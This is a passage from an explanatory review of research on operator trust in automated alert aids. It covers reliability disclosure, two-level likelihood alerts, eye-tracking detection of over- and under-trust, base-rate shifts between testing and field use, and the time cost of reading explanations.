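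This time the reliability figures did not improve performance significantly. People given a figure adjusted their use of the detector somewhat faster, while the others learned gradually from the feedback after each trial. In the first quarter, the frequency group accepted 48 percent of the detector's silences without checking, compared with 28 percent for the group with no figure. By the last quarter, the rates were 54 and 42 percent. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people revise their opinions slowly, since slow learners gain most from a figure at the start.

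The result doesn't show that disclosure is useless. With this detector, 67 percent of alerts and 75 percent of silences were correct, so the figures gave little guidance on which to check. In another of Schuler's experiments, participants who saw no figures scored highest when only 18 or 33 percent of alerts were true, apparently because they soon learned to ignore many of them. Schuler acknowledges that the scoring may have favoured those groups, but an aid's strengths are easier to use when they are obvious. The comparison was also too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 35 points, because scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 45. No two figures in the reanalysis were that far apart. Schuler had also recruited the group without figures for an earlier experiment.

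### Alerts with a level of certainty

Predictive values describe an aid's alerts on average. A likelihood alert gives the operator something more specific, because it indicates how strong the evidence is each time. The fault aid from the worked example, with its d′ of 2.12, could have two thresholds instead of one. Readings above the higher threshold would produce a "likely fault" alert, and those between the two would produce a "possible fault" alert. With 100 faults in 1,000 judgements, the results would be:

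| | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| "Likely fault" | 53 | 18 | 75% |
| "Possible fault" | 37 | 162 | 19% |

The sensors and software are the same in every row. The two-level alert differs only in keeping information that the single alert discards. An operator who has time can check every alert and has a chance to catch 90 of the 100 faults. When busy, the operator can check only the likely faults, which cuts the checks from 270 to 71 and still catches about half of the faults. In effect, the operator can raise the threshold during busy periods, which isn't possible when a designer fixes a single threshold in advance.

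An early experiment, which Schuler reviews, fits this reasoning. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) compared a two-state alert with a four-state one while people did a joystick tracking task. The four-state alert helped only when the tracking was difficult. Only six people took part, though they did about 8,000 trials. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, the first report of the four-drone experiment, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues also concluded that greater transparency may reduce the cry-wolf effect.

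Other results are less encouraging. Fletcher and colleagues (2017), also in Schuler's review, gave people a visual likelihood alert to help them spot possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar. The alert changed where people looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but it didn't make them better at telling submarines from other objects. Schuler also counts the traffic-alert experiments by Wickens and Colcombe among those in which people made poor use of likelihood information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people performed far below the ideal even though the aid indicated its certainty.

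These findings are consistent with the arithmetic. The benefit comes from deciding which alerts to skip, so an experiment that gives people time to check everything can show little of it.

### Detecting misplaced trust from eye movements

If a system could tell when an operator trusted an aid too much or too little, it could show the reliability figure only then. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tested whether eye movements reveal this. Ten people watched a map with up to ten moving targets and accepted or dismissed pop-up alerts about suspicious ones. They did 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels (50, 70, 80 and 90 percent) and knew the level beforehand.

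Participants rated their trust after every six tasks. Wang and colleagues estimated trust between ratings with a version of Guo and Yang's model. They labelled a person as under-trusting if the trust score, out of 100, was more than 5 percent below the aid's actual reliability, and as over-trusting if it was more than 5 percent above. They trained a machine-learning classifier to predict the label from the eye data.

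The classifier found 88 percent of the under-trust segments but only 51 percent of the over-trust ones, and labelled nearly all the rest as calibrated. The most informative measures were how long people spent moving their eyes and how that compared with the time they spent looking steadily at one place. People who trusted the aid too little tended to scan the screen more.

Explanation and eye-tracking are both less useful against overtrust than against distrust. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, explanation helped people use the less reliable software but did not help them catch the rare errors of the more reliable software. The eye-tracker was good at spotting people who doubted the aid but poor at spotting those who trusted it too much, perhaps because someone who has stopped checking looks much like someone calmly doing the job.

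The labels are questionable. A person who scores 70 on a trust questionnaire about an 80 percent reliable aid has not necessarily misjudged it, since the questionnaire doesn't measure how often they think the aid is right. With only ten people, the classifier may also have learned their individual habits. Wang and colleagues report that another model explained 90 percent of the variation in trust among the segments classified as calibrated. But that model also had the aid's reliability as an input, and trust in the calibrated category is by definition within 5 percent of reliability, so the model could have done well without any eye data.

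### When the figure doesn't hold in the field

Every disclosed figure comes from some set of tests, and an operator may use the aid under different conditions. Suppose the designers of Schuler's 74 percent detector printed its predictive values on the screen. Threats were present in 30 percent of the trials. If they were present in only 1 percent of cases in the field, and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the figures would change as follows:

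| | In testing (threats in 30%) | In the field (threats in 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 87% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 69% | 69% |
| Overall reliability | 74% | 69% |
| Alerts that are true | 54% | 3% |
| Silences that are correct | 92% | 99.8% |

An operator who believed that half of the alerts were true would be wrong by a factor of about 20. The figures that people use best depend most on the base rate. Hit and correct-rejection rates carry over better to settings with a different base rate, but people use them badly. Likelihood alerts also depend on the base rate. In the earlier example, 75 percent of the "likely fault" alerts were true when 10 percent of judgements involved faults, but only 21 percent would be true if 1 percent did.

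A designer could recalculate the predictive values from an estimate of the local base rate, or the system could keep a running count, such as "6 of the last 40 alerts were true". A running count is accurate only if somebody finds out whether each alert was true. An operator who dismisses an alert without looking may never find out, and hardly anyone checks whether the aid missed something when it gave no alert. Bad weather, a dirty lens or an enemy's new camouflage can also change the hit and false-alarm rates, and correcting for the base rate would not account for that.

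One experiment suggests that a wrong reliability figure may do little harm if people can see the aid's results for themselves. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), as Schuler describes their study, gave people a 75 percent reliable aid for dispatching trucks from a simulated warehouse and told some of them that it was more or less reliable than it was. Over two or four days, the false statements did not affect how much people complied with the aid or relied on it. A correct figure might not have had much lasting influence either. Drone operators who get little feedback have less information with which to correct a false figure.

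### Time to read an explanation

An explanation helps only an operator who has time to look at it. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller explanation saved 4.5 seconds per decision. The researchers attribute this to its icons and bar graphs, since most other studies had presented explanations as text. Participants had also watched a 20-minute training video on the display and had nothing else to do during the missions.

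Even at that speed, decisions can take up much of a mission. The students in the two-hour mission by Wohleber and colleagues had about two tasks a minute. If each task had taken 13.5 seconds, the time for a correct decision with the fuller explanation, the tasks would have filled 45 percent of the mission. At 18 seconds each, they would have filled 60 percent.

Whether an explanation saves time depends mainly on how long the check takes that it might replace. Suppose an explanation lets the operator dismiss half of the 18 false alarms in the worked example without checking them, and never leads the operator to dismiss a true alert. The operator then reads 27 explanations, one for each alert, to avoid 9 checks, so reading saves time only if

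time to read an explanation < one-third of the time to check an alert

If a check takes 45 seconds, an explanation is worth reading if it takes less than 15 seconds. If a check takes only a three-second glance, the operator would have to read the explanation in less than a second. For a gauge with a marked danger zone, looking at the needle is quicker than reading an explanation.
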